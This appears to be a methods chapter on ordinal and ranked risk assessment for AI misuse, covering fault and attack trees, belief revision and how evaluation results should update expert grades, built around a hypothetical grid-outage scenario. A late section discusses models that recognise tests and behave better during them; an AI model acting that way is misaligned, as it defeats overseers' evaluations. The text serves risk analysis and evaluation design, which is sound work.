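An analyst who has only orderings can't multiply weights, but she still has to know how one expert's levels relate to another's. Suppose the first expert gives T a surprise grade of 1 and C a grade of 3, while the second gives T a 2 and C a 1. If the analyst takes the higher grade for each step, T gets 2 and C gets 3, so C is more surprising. But on a purely ordinal scale, the second expert could have given T a 4 instead of a 2, because she means only that T surprises her more than C. T would then get 4 and C would still get 3, reversing the combined order although neither expert has changed her mind.

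If the experts don't share a scale, the analyst can use Halpern's method and rank only the pairs on which they all agree. A majority vote doesn't need a shared scale either, but it can produce a circular ranking. If three experts rank the steps A-T-C, T-C-A and C-A-T, two of them put A before T, two put T before C, and two put C before A.

The reference events can supply a shared scale if the experts understand them in the same way. Verbal labels alone are not enough. In Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, readers took a quiz on which percentages they would assign to phrases about likelihood, and their answers varied most for "realistic possibility". The official British definition is a 40–50% chance. Two advisers could both tell a minister that there is a realistic possibility of an attack and have very different chances in mind.

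MIT's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* describes a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor may order another scan after reading that pneumonia is "possible". The researchers represent each such phrase as a weighted range of probabilities rather than a single percentage. Later scans can show whether the patient had pneumonia, so the researchers can check the radiologist's wording against the result.

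The analyst has no such record of catastrophes, but she can test the words on familiar events. Suppose two experts both call the theft of the model "plausible". She asks each to describe the reference events in the same vocabulary. The first uses "plausible" for the hospital attack, at level 1, and the second uses it for the week-long storm outage, at level 3. If both know how often such attacks and storms happen, they disagree only about what the word means. They therefore only seemed to agree about the theft, because the first meant that it would be mildly surprising and the second meant that it would be as surprising as anything on the scale.

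## Combining steps and routes into a pathway

Once the experts have graded each step of the outage, the analyst has to work out a grade for the whole outage. Engineers approach such problems with fault trees, diagrams that work back from a disaster to the failures that could cause it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) traces the method to American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave such a low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back that NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. It relied instead on qualitative methods, such as listing the ways each part could fail. An analyst can draw a fault tree without probabilities, but she still needs a rule for combining the experts' grades.

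### Fault trees and their gates

The disaster at the top of the tree is called the top event, and gates connect it to the failures at the bottom, called basic events. The output of an "and" gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an "or" gate occurs if at least one does. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a road trip that fails if both the phone and the car fail, where the car fails if either the engine or the battery does.

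A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. The road trip has two minimal cut sets, {phone, engine} and {phone, battery}. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) counts finding minimal cut sets as qualitative analysis and estimating the top event's probability as quantitative analysis. In the outage tree, an "or" gate joins A and T, and an "and" gate joins its output to B and C. The minimal cut sets are {A, B, C} and {T, B, C}, which are the two routes.

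If the basic events are independent, the probability of an "and" gate's output is the product of its inputs' probabilities. For an "or" gate, the analyst multiplies the inputs' probabilities of not occurring and subtracts the result from 1. If the two car faults have probabilities of 10% and 40%, the car fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 46%. If the phone fails with probability 80%, the trip fails with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 36.8%.

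Security researchers draw similar diagrams, called attack trees, in which the top event is an attacker's goal. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) describes an additional gate whose inputs must occur in a fixed order. The outage diagram needs this gate because the group must have the model before using it to enter the network.

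An ordinary tree also assumes that an extra step by the attacker never makes success less likely, although the step might get the attacker noticed. If a theft would put grid operators on alert, for example, C should be more surprising after T than after A. The gates don't represent such effects, so the analyst has to include them in the conditional grades.

### Three sets of rules

The gates work differently on each scale:

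| Scale | "And" gate | "Or" gate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Multiply the conditional probabilities | Add, then subtract any overlap |
| Ranks | Add the conditional ranks | Take the smallest |
| Ordinal levels of possibility | Take the lowest | Take the highest |

Route 1 has a rank of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and route 2 has a rank of 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. The rank of G, the long outage, is the smaller of the two, 5.

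For the ordinal scale, the analyst subtracts each grade of surprise from 4, so 0 means impossible and 4 means fully possible. A and B have level 3, T has level 2 and C has level 1. Each route is as possible as its least possible step, which is C on both routes. Both routes therefore have level 1, and so does G.

The outage is quite implausible under both methods, but only the ranks put route 1 ahead of route 2. On the ordinal scale the routes tie, even though A is less surprising than T. The tie wouldn't help a company decide whether to spend money on account monitoring or on guarding the model's files, because it shows only that C is the least plausible step in both routes.

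The minimum gives the exact level of a route here because the grades are conditional. *Theory and application of possibility and evidence in reliability analysis* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the minimum would be only an upper limit if the analyst had graded each step separately. Two steps can each be fully possible and still exclude each other, as two rival diagnoses can.

Ragheb (2017), in *Probabilistic and Possibilistic Fault Tree Analysis*, works through a fault tree both ways. A mechanical latch fails if its linkage fails or if both of its control mechanisms fail. Each mechanism has two parts and fails if either part does. The linkage has a 1% probability of failure, and each of the four other parts has a 10% probability. The five minimal cut sets are the linkage alone and the four pairs with one part from each mechanism. Each set has a probability of 1%, so the latch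 fails with a probability of about 5%.

If we treat the same numbers as possibilities, the linkage has a possibility of 0.01 and each pair has a possibility of 0.1, so the latch's failure has a possibility of 0.1. If we convert them to ranks at one rank per factor of ten, the linkage has rank 2 and each other part has rank 1. Every route then has rank 2, and so does the latch's failure, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. The possibility is twice the 5% probability because taking the minimum doesn't account for a pair needing two failures. The rank's 1% is a fifth of the 5% probability because taking the smallest rank counts only one of the five routes.

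A list of numbers between 0 and 1 doesn't show which rules to use for combining them. In *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, Eisenberg and Alderson (2026) point out that the analyst adds an interpretation when she chooses between sums and products or minimums and maximums. She should therefore state her rules along with her result.

### Fuzzy and possibilistic fault trees

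Tanaka, Fan, Lai and Toguchi pioneered fuzzy fault trees in a 1983 paper, according to Dang and colleagues. A fuzzy fault tree replaces each probability with a fuzzy number, which gives every candidate value a degree between 0 and 1. In the road-trip example, the phone's failure probability might be 80% to degree 1 and 50% to degree 0.7. The trip's failure probability is then 36.8% to degree 1 and 23% to degree 0.7.

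The degrees follow the rules of possibility theory, but the calculation still multiplies the underlying probabilities. A fuzzy fault tree therefore expresses uncertainty about a probability and isn't a plausibility ordering. It would suit step B, for which the analyst has a rough figure of 20%, but not steps for which she can't defend any figure. Some engineers ask experts for words such as "very low", translate them into fuzzy numbers, and reduce each fuzzy number to a single probability before using the tree. Dang and colleagues object that this leaves no measure of uncertainty for the whole system.

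In 1991 Kai-Yuan Cai and colleagues developed "posbist" reliability, which describes failures with possibility measures instead of probabilities. The name comes from this assumption and a second one, that a system is either working or failed. Huang, Tong and Zuo (2004), in *Posbist fault tree analysis of coherent systems*, extended it to fault trees for systems that fail extremely rarely or have little statistical data. They defined the "and" and "or" operations on minimal cut sets and applied the method to a real safety system.

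*Measuring reliability under epistemic uncertainty* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defends the minimum with the example of a machine that needs all 300 of its components. The components are completely reliable, but cautious engineers estimate the reliability of each at 0.99. Multiplying these estimates gives the machine a reliability of only about 0.05, while taking the minimum gives 0.99. Kang and colleagues prefer the minimum because it doesn't compound the engineers' caution about each component.

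This is reasonable if the estimates are low only because the engineers are cautious. But if each component really had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 95% of such machines would have at least one failed component, and the minimum would still be 0.99. In an AI risk assessment, the minimum is cautious when the "and" gate joins steps that an attacker must complete, because extra steps never make the attack look harder. If the gate joins safeguards that must all hold, extra points of failure never make the defence look weaker, so the minimum is lenient.

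Kang and colleagues expect posbist reliability to confuse decision-makers, because if the possibility that a machine works is 0.8, the possibility that it fails must be 1. An analyst can avoid some of this confusion by also reporting necessity. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, started from about 370 publications and found that probabilistic methods still predominate and that practical use of alternatives such as possibility theory is limited in many fields.

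### Long chains

A chain of ten steps, each with a surprise of 1, has rank 10, so it is much less plausible than G, which has rank 5. But on the ordinal scale the chain is much more plausible than G, because its level is 4 − 1 = 3 and G's is 1. The chain's level on this scale would be the same whether it had one such step, ten or a thousand.

Rating a pathway by its least plausible step is right for one kind of difficulty, which attack trees illustrate, but it looks absurd if the steps are independent. If each of ten steps had a 10% chance of success, the whole chain would have a chance of one in ten billion. Even at 50% each, it would be about one in a thousand.

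Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use one general procedure for many measures of an attack, changing only the operations at the gates. To find the cheapest attack, they add the costs of the steps on each route and take the smallest total, as with ranks. To find the least skill an attacker needs, they take the skill required by the hardest step on each route and choose the route where it is lowest, which is the same rule the ordinal approach applies to surprise. Skill doesn't add up across steps the way cost does, because a burglar who can pick one lock of a certain quality can probably pick ten, while bribing ten guards takes ten bribes.

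The analyst can therefore ask whether a step is surprising mainly because of the ability it requires or because it needs separate luck, money or time. A rank of 10 greatly exaggerates the difficulty if one ability is enough for all ten steps, while a level of 3 greatly understates it if each step needs its own stroke of luck. Most real chains probably contain both kinds of step.

The ordinal scale has a related problem with backup defences. Suppose C requires three independent protections to fail, each with a surprise of 1. Adding the ranks gives C a grade of 3, which matches the outage table. On the ordinal scale, C would be no more surprising than the failure of a single protection, so an operator who paid for the second and third would get no credit for them. To give that credit, the analyst has to grade the joint failure directly, as she did with C, instead of deriving its grade from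 those of the individual failures.

An analyst can raise a step's rank by mistake when she describes the step in more detail. Suppose she divides the break-in, B, into sending a false email, obtaining a password and logging in. If she gives each part a rank of 1, B's rank rises from 1 to 3 and route 1's rises from 5 to 7, although the break-in is no harder than before. The conditional ranks of the parts must add up to the rank of the whole, so one part must have rank 1 and the other two rank 0. If that seems wrong, the unit of rank is too coarse, and she should either keep B as one step or multiply all the ranks by 3 before dividing it.

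### Many weak routes

Now suppose the group has fifty separate routes to a long outage, each with a rank of 5. An "or" gate takes the smallest rank, so G still has rank 5. If each rank stands for a factor of ten, every route has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. For events this rare the overlap is negligible, so the probabilities add up to about 5 in 10,000, which is fifty times the probability that corresponds to rank 5.

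The ordinal scale has the same fault, and it gives no way to measure the error. On any scale that combines routes by taking the maximum, fifty level-1 routes together are as plausible as one. Some probabilistic methods have this fault too. In an attack tree by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, a thief can get a PIN code by stealing a notebook, with a probability of 7%, or by a two-step attack on the encryption, with a probability of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 7.9% if they are independent. Using only the likeliest attack's probability understates this slightly, but the error would be much larger with fifty equally likely routes.

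The maximum doesn't increase when equally plausible routes are added. This makes it unreliable for separate routes, but also protects it from arbitrary changes in how the analyst divides a scenario. Suppose experts will put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of a break-in through one of the operator's suppliers, but won't go lower for any scenario they are shown. The analyst then lists fifty suppliers separately, and the experts give each the same limit. The maximum is still 1 in 1,000, but the limits now add up to 5%, although nobody has learned anything about the suppliers. The probabilities of the fifty mutually exclusive cases still add up to that of the original scenario, so the sum is only a looser limit on the same probability.

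With ranks or ordinal levels, splitting one route into fifty cases doesn't change the maximum, because the most plausible case keeps the route's original grade. But nobody can then tell from the maximum whether the list holds fifty ways into the network or one way described fifty times.

An analyst who reads possibilities as upper limits on probability needs evidence about all the routes together before she can use the maximum as the limit for an outage by any route. If fifty experts each say that a different route has a probability of at most 0.1%, their statements imply only that the probability of an outage by any route is at most 5%, not 0.1%.

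A simple remedy is to report the number of routes at the leading grade, for example "rank 5, by fifty routes". The analyst should merge routes that differ only in their description and count routes separately if different defences would stop them. If two systems have rank 5, but one has two routes at that rank and the other has fifty, she has a reason to worry more about the second, even if she can't say how much more.

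### Dependence

In *Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis*, Ferdous, Khan and colleagues (2011) argue that the usual assumption that events are independent is often unrealistic. One of their examples is a chemical reactor in which a reaction runs out of control if both the cooling and the protective system fail. The cooling fails with a probability of about 29%. The protective system fails if its dump valve fails (0.1%) or both of its automatic trips fail (1% each). If all these failures are independent, the probability of a runaway reaction is about 0.03%.

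If a common fault made the two trips always fail together, the probability of both failing would be 1% instead of 0.01%. The probability of a runaway reaction would then be about 0.3%, ten times as high, even though each part would be as reliable as before. Ferdous and colleagues handle such cases by asking experts to describe the dependence between events in words, from independent to perfectly dependent, and translating the words into coefficients between 0 and 1. "Strong" dependence, for instance, covers 0.45 to 0.85.

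An analyst who uses ranks asks for conditional grades instead. For the outage she needs six:

- the rank of A, of B given A, and of C given A and B;
- the rank of T, of B given T, and of C given T and B.

The outage table has only four because it treats B and C as equally surprising on both routes. She should check that assumption with the experts. A stolen copy may be more useful for a break-in than the company's own service, because the thieves can remove the copy's safeguards.

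If she mistakenly asks for unconditional grades, she counts some obstacles more than once. The least surprising way for B to happen is for the group to get the model's help first, so B's unconditional rank is 1 + 1 = 2. The least surprising way for C to happen is through all of route 1, so C's unconditional rank is 5. Adding these to A's rank gives route 1 a rank of 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 instead of 5, which makes the outage look less plausible than it is.

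The question for each step should also include a reminder of what the earlier steps show about the attacker. A group that has already got past a model's safeguards and into a grid operator's network is probably more capable than most criminal groups, so an expert who imagines an average group when grading C will give too high a rank.

A shared cause can lower a route's rank sharply. C happens only if all three protections fail, and each failure has a rank of 1, so C has a rank of 3 if they fail separately. But if a single stolen administrator's password would disable all three, and its theft also has a rank of 1, C's rank falls to 1. Route 1 then drops from 5 to 3, route 2 from 6 to 4, and G to 3. Careful conditional questions would reveal the shared cause, because once the first protection had failed, the failure of the other two would no longer be surprising.

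Combining grades gate by gate can miss a shared cause even when the tree includes it. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example with three possible steps, a, b and c, which cost 3, 2 and 4. The attacker needs a or b, and also b or c. The cheapest input to each "or" gate is b, so a program working up the tree adds 2 + 2 and gets 4. But the attacker needs to do b only once, so the attack costs 2. The same mistake with ranks would make a catastrophe look less plausible than it is. In the outage example, both routes use B and C, but this doesn't cause the same error because each route counts them once and an "or" gate joins the routes.

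To avoid counting a step more than once, the analyst can first list the minimal cut sets and then add up the ranks within each. This can take very long for a big tree because finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. With the ordinal rules, she can safely work gate by gate, because taking the minimum or maximum of a grade with itself gives the same grade.

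Shared causes can also limit the combined probability of many unlikely routes. Suppose 500 routes each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, which adds up to 5 in 1,000. If all of them rely on the same weakness in the operator's defences, and the probability that this weakness exists is 1 in 1,000, their combined probability can't be higher than 1 in 1,000.

### Pruning routes

A large tree can have thousands of routes, so the analyst will want to remove some. The analyst can always remove a route that has an impossible step, or one that contains every step of another route plus others. For example, a route on which the group both gets help from the company's service and steals a copy before breaking in adds nothing, because route 1 already leads to the outage with fewer steps.

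She can also stop working on a route before grading all its steps, because another step can't lower the route's rank or raise its ordinal level. If she is interested only in routes up to rank 5, she can drop one as soon as the ranks of its first few steps add up to 6 or more. But she should not drop a route just because nobody has studied it. Under the principle of minimal specificity, such a route starts out fully possible.

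Any other pruning is provisional. With a cut-off of 5, she would drop route 2, which has rank 6, and G would still have rank 5. Suppose the company then improves its safeguards and A's rank rises from 1 to 4. Route 1 now has rank 8, and so does G in the pruned tree. G's correct rank is 6, because the group could steal the model instead. A route is therefore safe to drop only if it would stay behind the leading route after every defence the company is considering. The analyst should also keep a list of dropped routes and the grades that ruled them out, so that she can restore a route if one of those grades changes.

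A cut-off can also hide a large total risk. Suppose 500 routes have rank 6 and one has rank 5. At a factor of ten per rank, the 500 routes have a combined probability of about 5 in 10,000, while the remaining route has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the analyst cuts the rank 6 routes, she discards about 98% of the risk without changing G's rank. Before applying a cut-off, she should count the routes just beyond it and check whether one defence would stop most of them.

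### Routes missing from the list

Analysts also leave out routes because they haven't thought of them. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system may fail in ways nobody anticipated. People may also misuse it in unexpected ways. In the outage example, the criminals might use another company's model, or trick one of the grid operator's own AI agents into letting them in.

A missing route can only make G more plausible. If r is the rank of an outage by some unlisted route, G's rank is the smallest of 5, 6 and r. If r is 3, G has rank 3, and the two listed routes don't affect the result. An incomplete list can therefore support only the claim that G is at least as plausible as rank 5. To claim that G is no more plausible than that, the analyst also needs grounds for believing that r is at least 5.

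An analyst can get some evidence of how many routes are missing by asking two teams to list routes independently. If each team finds 20 routes and 19 are on both lists, probably few remain of the kind these teams would notice. If only five are on both, the teams have found 35 routes between them, and a standard method for estimating animal populations from repeated catches gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 ÷ 5 = 80, with 45 still missing. The true total is probably higher, because the method assumes that all routes are equally easy to find and some are harder than others. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend searching both forwards from what an AI system can do and backwards from the harm.

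A better argument relies on a step that no route can avoid. If every long outage required the operator to fail to contain an attack, and this failure had a rank of at least 3 however the attack began, G would have a rank of at least 3 even if the analyst had overlooked many ways to begin it. This bound is weaker than the 5 she calculated from her two routes, but it doesn't depend on a complete list of routes. She would have to check that the 3 applies to every kind of attack. She obtained it for a group that broke in from outside with a model's help, and the operator might find it much harder to contain an attack by one of its own AI agents.

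## Revising the ordering when evidence arrives

The grades in the outage table record what the analyst thinks before anyone tests the model for this threat. When results arrive, she has to change the grade of one step and then of everything that depends on it. Philosophers and computer scientists call this belief revision, and they first developed the theory without numbers.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

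According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the field grew out of two lines of work. Programmers needed procedures for updating databases, and philosophers wanted to know how a rational person changes her mind. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory that still dominates the field, known as AGM after their initials. It describes a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. The set can change in three ways:

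- Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing.
- Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision adds a belief and removes whatever contradicts it.

A revision is a contraction followed by an expansion. If the analyst believes the group can't get help from the model and then learns that it can, she first gives up the old belief and then adds the new one.

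Logic doesn't determine which other beliefs she should give up. Suppose she believes that the model's safeguards would stop any outsider, and that the company's testers are no better than outsiders at getting past them. Then she learns that the testers succeeded. At least one of her two beliefs is false, but she could restore consistency by dropping either.

Gärdenfors's solution was to rank beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", roughly their usefulness in inquiry, and to give up the least entrenched first. Usefulness is a dangerous guide for a risk analyst, because a company may find it useful to believe that its safeguards work even if they don't. The analyst would do better to rank her beliefs by how surprised she would be if they were false. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting*, point out that an entrenchment ordering has the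 same structure as a necessity measure without numbers, so an analyst with a plausibility ordering already has what AGM requires.

### A second piece of evidence

*Belief Revision I* (Huber 2014) shows that AGM doesn't settle how to revise beliefs a second time. Sophia believes that it will be sunny on Wednesday, believes more firmly that it will rain on Tuesday, and believes most firmly that weather forecasts are always reliable. On Monday she learns that rain is forecast for both days, so she keeps her trust in forecasts and gives up the sunny Wednesday. But Tuesday turns out sunny, so either she misheard the forecast or forecasts aren't always reliable. Her ordering dates from before Monday, so it doesn't show how firmly she now holds her new belief about what the forecast was.

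AGM takes a set of beliefs and an ordering and produces a new set of beliefs, but no new ordering. That is enough for one change, but an analyst who gets test results every month needs a new ordering each time. Spohn proposed ranks to solve this problem. In his 1988 paper, *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, he aimed to give yes-or-no belief an account of change as good as the one probability theory already had.

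Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, added four rules to AGM instead. Suppose the analyst receives one report and then another:

1. If the later report implies the earlier one, she should end up with the same beliefs as if she had received only the later one.
2. If the later report contradicts the earlier one, she should again end up with the beliefs that the later one alone would have given her.
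3. If the later report alone would have left her believing the earlier one, she should believe the earlier one after receiving both.
4. If the later report alone wouldn't have made her reject the earlier one, she shouldn't reject it after receiving both.

Together, these rules let her move some states up when she learns that the group can get help from the model. She may move the states in which the group gets help up relative to those in which it doesn't, but she must keep the existing order within each set of states. The rules don't determine how far up the first set moves.

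Rule 2 can also discard good information. Suppose an analyst receives a report that thieves took both the model's files and the company's customer list, then a correction that they didn't take the files. Because the correction contradicts the report, she must believe what she would have believed on hearing the correction alone, so she loses the information about the customer list too. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* finds a general conflict between the four rules and the principle that new evidence should not change unrelated beliefs. Ranks have the same problem because they satisfy all four rules, as Huber (2014) notes in *Belief Revision II*. In practice, the analyst can fix this by entering the two thefts as separate pieces of evidence, so that the correction cancels only one.

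### Spohn's rule

The simplest way to revise ranks is to replace each one with its conditional rank given the evidence. This gives the negation of the evidence an infinite rank, so the evidence becomes certain and no later finding could overturn it, but few test results are reliable enough to justify that.

Spohn's rule lets the analyst choose a firmness, n. The evidence E gets rank 0 and its negation gets rank n. Ranks conditional on E, and ranks conditional on its negation, stay as they were. The new rank of any event X is then:

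κ′(X) = min(κ(X given E), κ(X given not E) + n)

Suppose tests now support A, the claim that the group gets usable help from the model, with firmness 2. A moves from rank 1 to rank 0, and its negation moves from 0 to 2. To find the new rank of G, the long outage, the analyst needs two conditional ranks. Given A, the group still has to break in (1) and defeat the operator's defences (3), so G has rank 4. Without A, the group has to steal a copy first (2), so G has rank 6.

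| | Before the tests | After the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| Not A | 0 | 2 |
| G given A | 4 | 4 |
| G given not A | 6 | 6 |
| G | min(1 + 4, 0 + 6) = 5 | min(0 + 4, 2 + 6) = 4 |

The outage is now one rank less surprising, the amount that A contributed before. The route through theft stays at rank 6 because T is independent of A.

The rule settles what AGM left open in Sophia's case. Huber supposes that she accepts the news of the forecast with firmness 13, after which she believes in the reliability of forecasts with firmness 6. When she sees the sun on Tuesday, she therefore gives up her belief that forecasts are always reliable and keeps her belief about what this one predicted. She also goes back to expecting a sunny Wednesday.

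In the outage example, G would have rank 4 at any firmness from 0 up, because once the analyst stops disbelieving A, further confidence in A can't make the outage any less surprising. The firmness matters when more evidence arrives. Spohn's rule is easy to misuse at that point, because n is how firmly she believes E after taking everything into account, not how strong the new evidence is by itself.

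Prakash Shenoy proposed a version in 1991 in which the number does measure the strength of the evidence. The analyst adds that number to the ranks of the states that the evidence counts against, then subtracts a constant from every rank so that the lowest is 0 again. If she believes A with firmness 2 and gets contrary evidence of strength 1, she still believes A, but only with firmness 1. Contrary evidence of strength 3 would return A to rank 1 and G to rank 5.

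Now suppose that, with A believed at firmness 2, a hasty second test also supports A, but only weakly. The analyst writes down a 1. What happens next depends on what she takes the 1 to mean:

| Treatment of the second result | Firmness of A afterwards |
|---|---|
| New overall verdict (Spohn's rule) | 1 |
| Unreliable report on an ordinal scale | 2 |
| Independent evidence (Shenoy's version) | 3 |

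Under the first treatment, a test that supports A makes her less sure of it. The middle row follows a rule from Dubois and Prade, who distinguish evidence that fixes a new degree of certainty from a report that may be wrong. On an ordinal scale, a weak report that may be wrong can't reduce a certainty that is already higher. The rule gives the right answer if the second test only repeated part of the first, but adding the numbers is right if the tests were independent.

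Huber also interprets the firmness of a belief as the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to contradict it before the person gave it up. Someone who believes A with a firmness of 2 would give it up after two such sources contradicted it. He admits that real sources are usually neither independent nor minimally reliable, so the analyst can use this interpretation to think about the number but hardly to measure it.

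### Learning on a scale of possibility

An analyst who learns that A is true can update the ordering with either of two rules, which come from the two main definitions of conditional possibility. Both rules make states in which A is false impossible and the most plausible remaining states fully possible. The min-based rule leaves the other remaining states at their old possibility levels, while the product-based rule divides those levels by the prior possibility of A.

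On the ordinal scale from 0 to 4, A had level 3 and G had level 1. When the analyst learns A under the min-based rule, the level 3 states in which the criminal group gets help rise to 4, but the states that include a long outage stay at 1. G therefore stays at 1 too. C still determines G's level, even though the group now has help.

The min-based rule can also lose an expert's judgement. B had level 3 given A, so "A and B" also had level 3. Since this equals A's level, the rule raises B, the break-in, to 4 once the analyst learns A, as if it were no surprise. She should keep the experts' conditional levels and recalculate from them.

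The product-based rule does reflect the warning, but it requires possibility values that are meaningful as numbers. If each rank halves the possibility, G starts at 1/32 and A at 1/2. Dividing G's value by A's gives 1/16, or rank 4, the same as before.

Benferhat and Kreinovich (2016) prove that only the min-based rule satisfies six conditions, one of which is that relabelling the levels without changing their order must not affect the result. An analyst who has a purely ordinal scale and accepts all six conditions therefore has no alternative to that rule. She can still report the level of every step alongside the level of the route. The steps of Route 1 had levels of 3, 3 and 1 before the tests and have levels of 4, 3 and 1 now, so a regulator could see that one obstacle has gone.

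### How much a test result should count

The firmness of 2 for A came from nowhere in particular. To justify it, the analyst can ask how surprising the test result would be if A were true, and how surprising if A were false. The law of conjunction for ranks then gives the strength of a result E as evidence for A:

strength = κ(E given not A) − κ(E given A)

She adds this to A's two-sided rank, which started at −1 because she disbelieved A with rank 1. The table shows invented numbers for several results, each considered on its own.

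| Result | Surprise if A is true | Surprise if A is false | Strength for A | New two-sided rank of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers repeatedly get usable help | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Skilled testers try for weeks and fail | 2 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Two testers try for an afternoon and fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Investigators trace an attack elsewhere to the model's help | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| An attack elsewhere, with no record of AI's role | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

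The firmness of 2 comes from the top row. If criminals couldn't get help from the model, repeated success in tests would be hard to explain, though not impossible, since the testers may know the model better than any outsider.

A failed attempt to draw out an ability is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have lacked the skill, time or tools to find it. A failure after one afternoon would be unsurprising even if A were true, so it doesn't change the ranks. If skilled testers fail for several weeks, A's rank rises from 1 to 3 and G's from 5 to 6. Evidence of this kind can't raise G above 6, because the group could still steal a copy.

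When a model passes an evaluation, the analyst has to check which step the evaluation concerns. Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement at their workshop that developers should build tests around particular risk scenarios instead of using general tests. They see promise in open-ended exercises closer to real conditions, such as the simulated networks, or "cyber ranges", of the UK's AI Security Institute. If the model refuses a hundred crude requests for malware, that is evidence about A only to the extent that the criminals would ask crudely, and it is not evidence about T.

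Incidents are useful evidence because they come from the real world, but people choose which ones to report. Workshop participants worried about selection effects, such as developers publicising their successes but not their failures. Incident records also often leave out AI's role. A year without a recorded AI-assisted attack is therefore weak evidence against A, since the records would probably look much the same if A were true. A break-in with no known AI involvement still adds a case to the statistics for step B.

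One result can also affect several steps. Jackson and colleagues expect a model that is good at writing malware to be good at evading detection too. Spohn's rule doesn't allow for this by default, since it keeps the ranks conditional on A fixed. If the testers got much better help than expected, the analyst has learned more than A. If help of this quality would make a break-in unsurprising, B's rank falls to 0 and G's falls to 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 instead of 4. She should divide A into ordinary and expert help before revising.

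The analyst also has to distinguish learning about the world from a change in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. Somebody who is told that there is a book on the table can conclude that there is no magazine, but if they are told that a friend has just put a book there, there may be a magazine as well. Similarly, if the company retrains its model after a test, the old result applies to the old model, and the analyst should grade A again for the new one.

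### When the model can tell it is being tested

Participants at the same workshop listed evaluation awareness among the problems with test data. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may refuse dangerous requests during the test and comply with them afterwards. Passing the test would then be unsurprising whether or not criminals could get help from the model.

Let W be the claim that the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Suppose a pass would have surprise 2 if A were true and W false, but 0 if both were true. If W has rank 1 and is independent of A, the least surprising explanation of a pass, given A, is that the model recognised the test. That explanation has rank 1, so the pass counts against A with strength 1 instead of 2. If W wouldn't surprise the analyst at all, the pass isn't evidence against A. However thorough the test is, a pass can't count against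 A with a strength greater than the rank of W.

If a model knows it is being tested, that usually undermines an alarming result less than a reassuring one, because a model that behaves better under test wouldn't produce an alarming result. But a model might help the testers because it recognises that the exercise is harmless, and then their success is weaker evidence of how it would respond to a real criminal.

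The order of discovery creates a further difficulty. Suppose the analyst takes the pass to have strength 1 and raises A's rank from 1 to 2. A month later, researchers show that the model does recognise this test (W). She ought to return A to rank 1, since the pass no longer counts as evidence. But if she entered the pass directly as a new rank for A, Spohn's rule leaves A at 2, because W was independent of A before the revision and stays independent afterwards. Huber mentions that the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg raises a general form of this objection against both ranking theory and the standard rules for revising probabilities.

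The remedy is to treat the pass itself as an event, with its own ranks given A and W:

| | Rank before the test | Added surprise of a pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and the model recognises the test | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A, and it doesn't | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Not A, and the model recognises the test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not A, and it doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the pass, A has rank 2, as before. When the analyst learns W, only the rows in which the model recognises the test remain. Their totals are 2 with A and 1 without it, so A's conditional rank is 2 − 1 = 1, and the test has automatically lost its weight. This method takes more work than typing in a new grade, but it is worth using for any test whose reliability may later be questioned.

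### Double counting and hindsight

Suppose the model passes five evaluations, and each would count against A with strength 2 on its own. Adding these strengths raises A's rank from 1 to 11. On the scale of reference events, a storm that blacks out the region for more than a week has a rank of only 3.

If all five evaluations drew their requests from the same library, one gap in that library could explain all five passes. Suppose such a gap has a rank of 1. Given A, five passes are then no more surprising than the gap, so their combined strength is 1 and A's rank rises only to 2. The analyst can detect the mistake by asking, before the second evaluation, how much another pass would surprise her if A were true and the model had already passed the first. If it would not surprise her at all, the second pass adds no evidence against A. Other warning signs are a grade that climbs with the number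 of tests instead of the number of different methods, and a single discovery that discredits all the results.

Choosing the firmness after seeing the result is harder to catch. A hopeful analyst may decide that the test was demanding after a pass, or that the testers had unrealistic access after a failure. Spohn's rule doesn't prevent this, because it allows any firmness n.

The ranks provide one check, because a pass and a failure can't both count against A. Each would have to be surprising if A were true, but the model must either pass or fail, so at least one result must be unsurprising. An analyst whose grade for A becomes more reassuring whatever the result has therefore made a mistake. Often she has reasoned that a failure is good news because the company will now fix the fault. The fix would change the situation she is grading, and it needs its own test.

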